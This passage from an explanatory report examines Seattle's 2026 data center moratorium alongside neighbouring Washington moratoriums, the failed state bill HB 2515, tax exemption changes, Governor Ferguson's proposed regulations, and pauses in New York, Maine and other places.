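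The council had largely accepted this argument before it voted, which is why the moratorium allows smaller sites and lets existing ones expand. Eric McConaghy of the council's staff reminded the committee that the city government relies on data centers too. During the moratorium, a Seattle hospital can still find space for its records, and its provider can apply to expand if it needs more room.

The opinion writer's list does show an inconsistency among some campaigners. They asked for a permanent ban on all new data centers, which would eventually make it harder for hospitals and emergency services to keep their computers nearby. Ben Jones of 350 Seattle was more flexible, telling Sundberg that the group wanted to be ambitious about what large data centers would have to contribute before they became a net benefit to surrounding communities.

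## Nearby cities, Washington State and the rest of the country

Seattle's moratorium applies only within city limits. A developer who cannot build in SoDo can consider sites in Tukwila, eastern Washington or Oregon, where the data center would still draw on the same Northwest power grid. No company is known to have moved a project out of Seattle because of the moratorium. Several nearby governments passed their own moratoriums within weeks, and state lawmakers plan to take up data centers in January 2027.

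### Whether projects have moved

The company behind the Tukwila proposal that was still active in late May had asked City Light about the site before anyone in Seattle proposed a ban, so the proposal isn't an example of displacement.

Officials in other places have not reported a rush of developers either. In July, Federal Way's council president, Susan Honda, said the city had received no interest in a data center and no applications (Josie, *Federal Way passes 1-year moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Skagit County, about 60 miles north of Seattle, had no formal proposals that month (KIRO 7, *Skagit County hits pause on building data centers to protect farmlands*, 2026).

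Both statements came within about five weeks of Seattle's vote, too soon to settle the question. A developer needs months to find land and get an estimate from a utility. Nondisclosure agreements can hide these early stages, so displacement could be happening without anyone outside the negotiations knowing.

Tukwila is the easiest nearby alternative for a developer. Its code permits data centers in seven commercial and industrial zones, according to Bauer's (2026) guide for local officials, *How Can Local Governments Prepare for Data Centers?* Milton, a small city near Tacoma, prohibits them in every zone. Renton limits them to 200,000 square feet, but this only loosely limits their power use. Digital Realty's proposed building in Santa Clara had 132 MW of generators in 575,000 square feet, or about 230 watts per square foot. At that density, Renton's limit would allow about 46 MW.

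For the regional power supply, it makes little difference which Northwest city a data center is in. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, which plans for four states, has projected that data centers and chip factories could add 2,200 to 4,800 average megawatts of demand by 2030, according to MRSC's *What the Data Center Boom Means for Washington Local Governments*. The five data centers proposed in Seattle, at 369 MW, would have made up 8 to 17 percent of that growth if they had run at full load all year. Building them in other Northwest cities would have changed who lived near the generators, who collected the taxes and which utility had to obtain the electricity.

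### Moratoriums in nearby cities and counties

Burien, just south of Seattle, acted first. Its council voted unanimously on June 29, 20 days after Seattle's, according to The B-Town Blog. The City of Burien's *Ordinance No. 905* lasts one year and applies above 20 MVA, with a definition of "data center" that matches Seattle's almost word for word. It differs from Seattle's in two useful ways:

- It states that the ban applies only to future applications and does not affect developers who had already filed a complete one. Seattle's ordinance has no such sentence, so people had to guess what would happen to Digital Realty's building.
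- It has no allowance for existing sites to add up to 20 MVA.

The Burien ban may apply in Boulevard Park, one of the areas that City Light mentioned in April. The neighborhood lies partly in Burien and partly in unincorporated King County, so whether a project there could go ahead would depend on its exact address.

Federal Way, between Seattle and Tacoma, voted unanimously on July 7 for a 12-month moratorium. Residents were worried that a building of more than one million square feet planned for the Wild Waves amusement park site might be a data center. Josie points out that the plans show loading docks on two sides, which suggests an ordinary warehouse. Honda said she and two other councilmembers had asked Jeff Stock whether he was interested in building a data center there, and he answered, "Absolutely not."

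Federal Way's council was responding to a rumor, but its procedure was better than Seattle's at preventing a rush to file. Honda added the moratorium to the agenda at the start of the meeting and the council passed it the same night, whereas Seattle had given developers 54 days' notice. Because the council acted so quickly, residents had almost no chance to comment before the vote.

Skagit County's six-month pause is shorter and covers only unincorporated areas. The county held a public hearing on it in mid-July. Given the state's 60-day limit for holding a hearing, the pause probably expires between mid-November and mid-January unless the commissioners renew it.

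In August, PBS reported that ten Washington cities and counties besides Seattle had passed moratoriums. MRSC names eight: Burien, Federal Way, Marysville, Moses Lake, Renton, Spokane, Skagit County and Snohomish County. Tukwila is not on MRSC's list.

No proposal for a King County moratorium is known, though Lauren Redfield of Washington AI Resistance told KIRO 7 on the day of Seattle's vote that "we need to pass this at the county level." A county moratorium would cover land that Seattle's does not, including some unincorporated areas where City Light delivers power and the county decides the zoning. It would not apply inside Tukwila or any other city.

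Washington had local pauses well before the current AI boom. An online list, *Washington Moratoria*, includes 2018 pauses in Wenatchee, Moses Lake and Douglas County, where cryptocurrency miners were then looking for cheap hydropower. Wenatchee extended its pause in 2019 and has since rescinded it.

### What House Bill 2515 would have done

A state law on data centers could apply to every utility and city in Washington, and the legislature nearly passed one in early 2026. Governor Bob Ferguson had set up a data center working group soon after taking office in 2025, and its preliminary report came out that December. In January, Representative Beth Doglio, a Democrat from Olympia, introduced House Bill 2515.

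The bill covered what it called "emerging large energy use facilities," including data centers that use more than 20 MW. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington Legislature Punts Comprehensive Data Center Legislation to Next Year* (2026) and Route Fifty's *It’s lights out for Washington legislature’s effort to regulate data centers* (2026) describe its main requirements:

- **Costs.** Each utility that served large data centers would have had to publish rates or policies that kept their costs off other customers' bills.
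- **Shortages.** Utilities would have had to set rules for cutting data centers' use of grid power during an energy emergency.
- **Clean energy.** Data centers would have had to develop and rely on their own renewable power.
- **Reporting.** Operators would have had to disclose more about their energy and water use.
- **A state fee.** Data centers would have paid a fee based on their energy use. It would have raised more than $30 million a year to weatherize low-income homes and pay for AI education.

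City Light's July terms do much of what the bill would have done for Seattle, and they start at a lower threshold of 10 MVA, so the bill would have had its largest effect in areas served by other utilities. Its rule on costs, like City Light's terms, would not have kept data centers served by other utilities from raising regional wholesale prices. Its clean energy and shortage rules might have helped by adding supply or reducing demand when power was scarce.

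### How the bill failed

The House passed the bill 51 to 41, but lawmakers kept weakening it. One amendment cut the state fee. In the Senate, Manka Dhingra, a Democrat from Redmond, wrote a version that dropped the requirement that data centers build their own renewable power. Senators were expected to choose that version if they voted at all.

Microsoft and Amazon had been lobbying against the bill in private. Microsoft, which has about 30 data centers in the state, publicly opposed it on the Friday before a key deadline, according to GeekWire. Lauren McDonald, who directs the company's government affairs in Washington, told a Senate committee that the bill was "uniquely anti-competitive." The bill died after the Senate Ways and Means Committee put it on the agenda for Monday, March 2, but did not vote on it.

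Industry lobbyists mainly argued that the reporting rules could reveal trade secrets, that utilities already had the power to charge large customers properly, and that nobody can simply switch off a data center that serves hospitals and 911 call centers. The second point was true in Tacoma and Seattle, where the cities' utilities wrote their own terms without a state law. But customers of a utility that chose not to do this would have no protection.

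The objection about hospitals was partly fair. The bill would have limited data centers to backup power when the grid was short of electricity, so the servers could have kept running, but mostly on diesel. As with City Light's terms, letting operators use batteries or cut back computing instead would avoid the extra exhaust.

Doglio blamed the technology companies, saying that when states ask them to keep their promises, "their commitment evaporates." Two days after the deadline, the White House announced that major technology companies had pledged to pay for the extra power that AI data centers need. A pledge is weaker than a published rate, and it is unclear whether this one covers colocation companies like those that approached Seattle.

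The legislature did pass a narrower measure, Senate Bill 5982, which makes clear that large customers, including data centers, have to meet the same clean energy deadlines as utilities. State law requires utilities to be carbon neutral by 2030 and to use only renewable or non-emitting power by 2045.

### The sales tax exemptions

The legislature also repealed part of a tax break for data centers. Washington created it in 2010 to exempt data centers in rural counties from sales tax on servers, replacement servers and the labor to install them. In 2022 lawmakers extended it to King, Pierce and Snohomish counties. Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* reports that data centers in those three counties saved $42.4 million over three years. That is about $14 million a year, a small part of the statewide total, which the governor's working group put at more than $118 million in 2023.

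Senate Bill 6231 ended the tax exemption for replacing and refurbishing data center equipment. It took effect on July 1, according to *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives* (Plautz, 2026). Operators replace their servers every few years, so this exemption could be the larger part of the tax break over a data center's life. The exemption for new data centers remains.

House Bill 2515 failed, but the tax bill passed in the same session, probably because the state needed the money. Its sponsor, Senator Noel Frame of Seattle, said in public testimony that balancing the budget required hard choices, GeekWire reported.

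The state's gain from the repeal is unclear. Ferguson's office projected $60 million a year, while Sundberg puts it at about $50 million. Ending the remaining exemption would raise about $25 million more, for a total of $75 million to $85 million. That is less than half of the nearly $200 million in tax breaks that Front and Centered found for 2025. The governor's office did not answer Sundberg's question about the gap. Data centers may have bought an unusually large amount of equipment in 2025, or the larger figure may include local sales tax, which the state does not keep.

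### Governor Ferguson's plan

On November 30, Ferguson spoke at a Seattle rally organized by environmental groups and said he wanted Washington to have "the most comprehensive data center regulations in the country." Doglio and Senator Victoria Hunt, who are sponsoring the legislation, joined him. The plan has five main parts, according to the Washington Governor's Office's *Governor Ferguson announces plan to end data center tax breaks* (2026) and Robinson:

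- Developers would pay for the power they use, without raising costs for existing customers.
- Operators would publicly report their water and energy use.
- Data centers would have to meet strict water standards and contribute to the state's clean energy goals.
- State and local agencies could not sign nondisclosure agreements about data center projects.
- The state would end the exemption for new data centers.

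The ban on nondisclosure agreements would matter most in Seattle. Presumably, City Light could no longer promise developers the secrecy it gave the four companies in 2026, so residents and the mayor would probably learn about proposals earlier. Some developers would probably approach private utilities first, because the ban as described covers only public agencies.

The rule on power costs would have less effect in Seattle, where City Light already has one. Ending the tax exemption could raise costs for Digital Realty and Carlyle if their buildings would otherwise qualify, but most of the benefit so far has gone to data centers in rural counties.

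The legislation was not final in early December. Doglio told Santos (2026), in *Washington state sets its sights on data centers*, that it would go further than House Bill 2515, particularly on reporting. The session runs from January 11 through late April. Ferguson told Santos, "It's getting done this year." He has some reason to be confident, since public opinion has moved against data centers and he says their operators are now negotiating. But the last bill also had strong support among Democrats until its final days. The tax change has the best chance, because Ferguson will put it in his budget and the legislature has already passed a similar change.

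The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Microsoft and Amazon, opposes ending the exemption. Khara Boender of the coalition wrote that ending it could hurt the state's ability to compete for investments that "employ tens of thousands of skilled trades people." The concern about competition is reasonable, because 37 states offered data centers tax exemptions as of 2025. But the governor's working group counted only 8,990 direct data center jobs in Washington in 2023, so Boender must be including many construction workers, whose jobs on any one site are temporary.

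### The call for a three-year moratorium

Front and Centered helped sponsor the rally where Ferguson spoke, but it wants the state to go further. It is asking for a three-year moratorium on new data centers and plans to work with lawmakers on a bill for the 2027 session, according to KIRO 7's *Washington groups seek three-year moratorium on new data centers* (2026). Ford (2026) reported on December 1 in *More regulation, end tax breaks* that more than 100 organizations support a complete pause.

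The group bases its case partly on a July report that surveyed 30 Washington communities and found they had no energy or water to spare for very large data centers. Jamie Hearn of Front and Centered told KIRO 7 that the problem was how pollution, water shortages and other factors "come together and compound existing harms." The conservation group Columbia Riverkeeper also argues that data centers put the state's clean energy goals at risk (McNealy, 2026, in *Take Action*).

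Hearn's argument about combined harm is good, and reviewing permits one project at a time is a poor way to account for that harm. The survey is weaker support for a statewide ban. Front and Centered chose the communities that data centers affect most, so the results are weak evidence about places with plenty of water or spare grid capacity.

Unlike a local ban, a statewide moratorium would stop developers from moving to another Washington city. They could still move to Oregon, which shares the regional grid and has most of Amazon's Northwest data centers. A statewide moratorium would also cost some towns far more than Seattle's ban costs Seattle. Data centers reportedly provide about 75 percent of Quincy's property tax revenue. A pause on all new data center construction would also block small colocation sites unless the bill exempted them.

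Timing would be another problem, because a bill that lawmakers debated from January to April would give developers months to file applications, unless it also covered projects already under review. Developers filed two applications during Seattle's much shorter debate.

Some Democrats oppose a moratorium. In July, state Representative April Berg urged fellow legislators to write good regulations rather than bans (Skibell, 2026, *Meet the progressive Democrat bucking data center moratoriums*). The governor also favors regulation, so a three-year moratorium looks unlikely to pass in 2027. The proposal may still help Doglio and Hunt by making their bill look moderate by comparison.

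### New York, Maine and other pauses

New York Governor Kathy Hochul changed her position on a data center moratorium within two months. In May, she said she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium" and did not want to be inhospitable to a growing industry, according to Campbell's *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). On June 4, the state legislature passed a one-year moratorium, 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Instead of signing it, Hochul issued a narrower executive order on July 14, which made New York the first state with a moratorium in force.

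The order tells the state's environmental agency to stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for data centers of 50 MW or more, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. The state is meanwhile preparing a general study of their environmental effects. The order compares with the local bans in Seattle and Burien as follows:

| | Seattle | Burien | New York's order |
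|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Five inquiries totaling 369 MW | General concern; the ordinance names no project | 30 pending applications |
| Size | Above 20 MVA | Above 20 MVA | 50 MW or more |
| Length | 365 days | One year | Up to one year |
| Main exemption | Existing sites can add up to 20 MVA | Complete applications already filed | Complete applications already filed |
| Expires | June 2027 | June 2027 | July 2027 at the latest |

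All five of Seattle's original proposals would have met New York's threshold, although the smallest, at about 52 MW, only narrowly. New York's order may also apply to projects at a later stage than Seattle's moratorium did. Asked about a $19.4 billion project in Genesee County, a Hochul staff member said the order was expected to affect projects that still needed certain state environmental permits, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026).

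The legislature's bill would go further than the order. It applies to data centers above 20 MW and also requires environmental impact assessments, separate rates for electricity and water, and labor protections, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Hochul's office called the bill complicated and said it needed time to work through the details with legislators. Hochul made the pause central to her reelection campaign and won in November. The bill was still unsigned early that month, when the environmental coalition NY Renews asked supporters in *Gov Hochul* (2026) to press her to sign it by the end of the year. She is not known to have signed or vetoed it since.

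Maine nearly became the first state to adopt a moratorium. Its legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, a week after Wilson's first statement in Seattle. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Mills did not object to a moratorium in principle but vetoed the bill because it had no exemption for a $550 million project in Jay, a former mill town that she said needed the jobs. She also signed a law that removed data centers from the state's business tax incentives. Seattle's councilmembers avoided a similar fight by exempting existing sites, and the city had no large project under way that a ban would have canceled.

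In early June, voters in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, went further than any of these places by approving a permanent ban, which many speakers in Seattle wanted for their city. CoStar describes the Monterey Park ban as probably the first to pass by ballot initiative. DeKalb County, near Atlanta, extended its temporary ban that month through September 30, and West Haven, Connecticut, adopted a one-year ban.

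Other governments chose to regulate data centers without a moratorium. Anchorage, Alaska, limits them to commercial and industrial zones and makes developers show that the utility has enough capacity. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott told state regulators in June to make data centers pay in full for the electric infrastructure they need. These measures resemble what critics of Seattle's moratorium wanted the city to do.

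### Whether Seattle was the largest city to act

It is doubtful that Seattle is the largest city in the country to pause large data centers, although KIRO 7 called it that and CoStar said it would be. *‘This is Seattle’s position on AI’* (2026) places Seattle "among the largest" and lists Minneapolis, Denver, Baltimore and Indianapolis as cities that had already halted data center construction in some way.

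Whether Seattle was the largest city with a moratorium depends on Indianapolis, which had about 888,000 residents in the 2020 census, compared with 737,000 in Seattle, 716,000 in Denver, 586,000 in Baltimore and 430,000 in Minneapolis. If Indianapolis had a comparable moratorium by June 9, Seattle was the second largest, but Seattle could still have been the largest if Indianapolis's pause was narrower or less formal. DeKalb County, with 764,000 residents, was also slightly bigger than Seattle, although it is not a city.

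Denver and Minneapolis approved data center moratoriums before Seattle did. Seattle stood out for its place in the technology industry, as the home of Amazon and its cloud computing business.

### How many places have a moratorium

The number of local moratoriums rose quickly in 2026, but there is no reliable national count for December. By about May, cities and counties had adopted more than 54, and at least 12 states had moratorium bills, according to a count by the research group Good Jobs First that Davis Wright Tremaine cited. On June 9, The Seattle Times' *Seattle passes moratorium on new data centers amid national backlash* (2026) reported a total of more than 70 cities and counties.

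The two figures may not use the same method, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of growth. The first figure also covers all moratoriums adopted, including any no longer in force, and many are short freezes that last only while officials update the zoning. Seattle, Burien and Federal Way all acted on or after June 9, adding at least three moratoriums.

Dozens more communities approved limits on data centers in the November elections, according to Santos, but not all of these limits are moratoriums. The best estimate for early December is therefore that well over 70 local governments have adopted a moratorium at some point, and that some of those moratoriums have expired.
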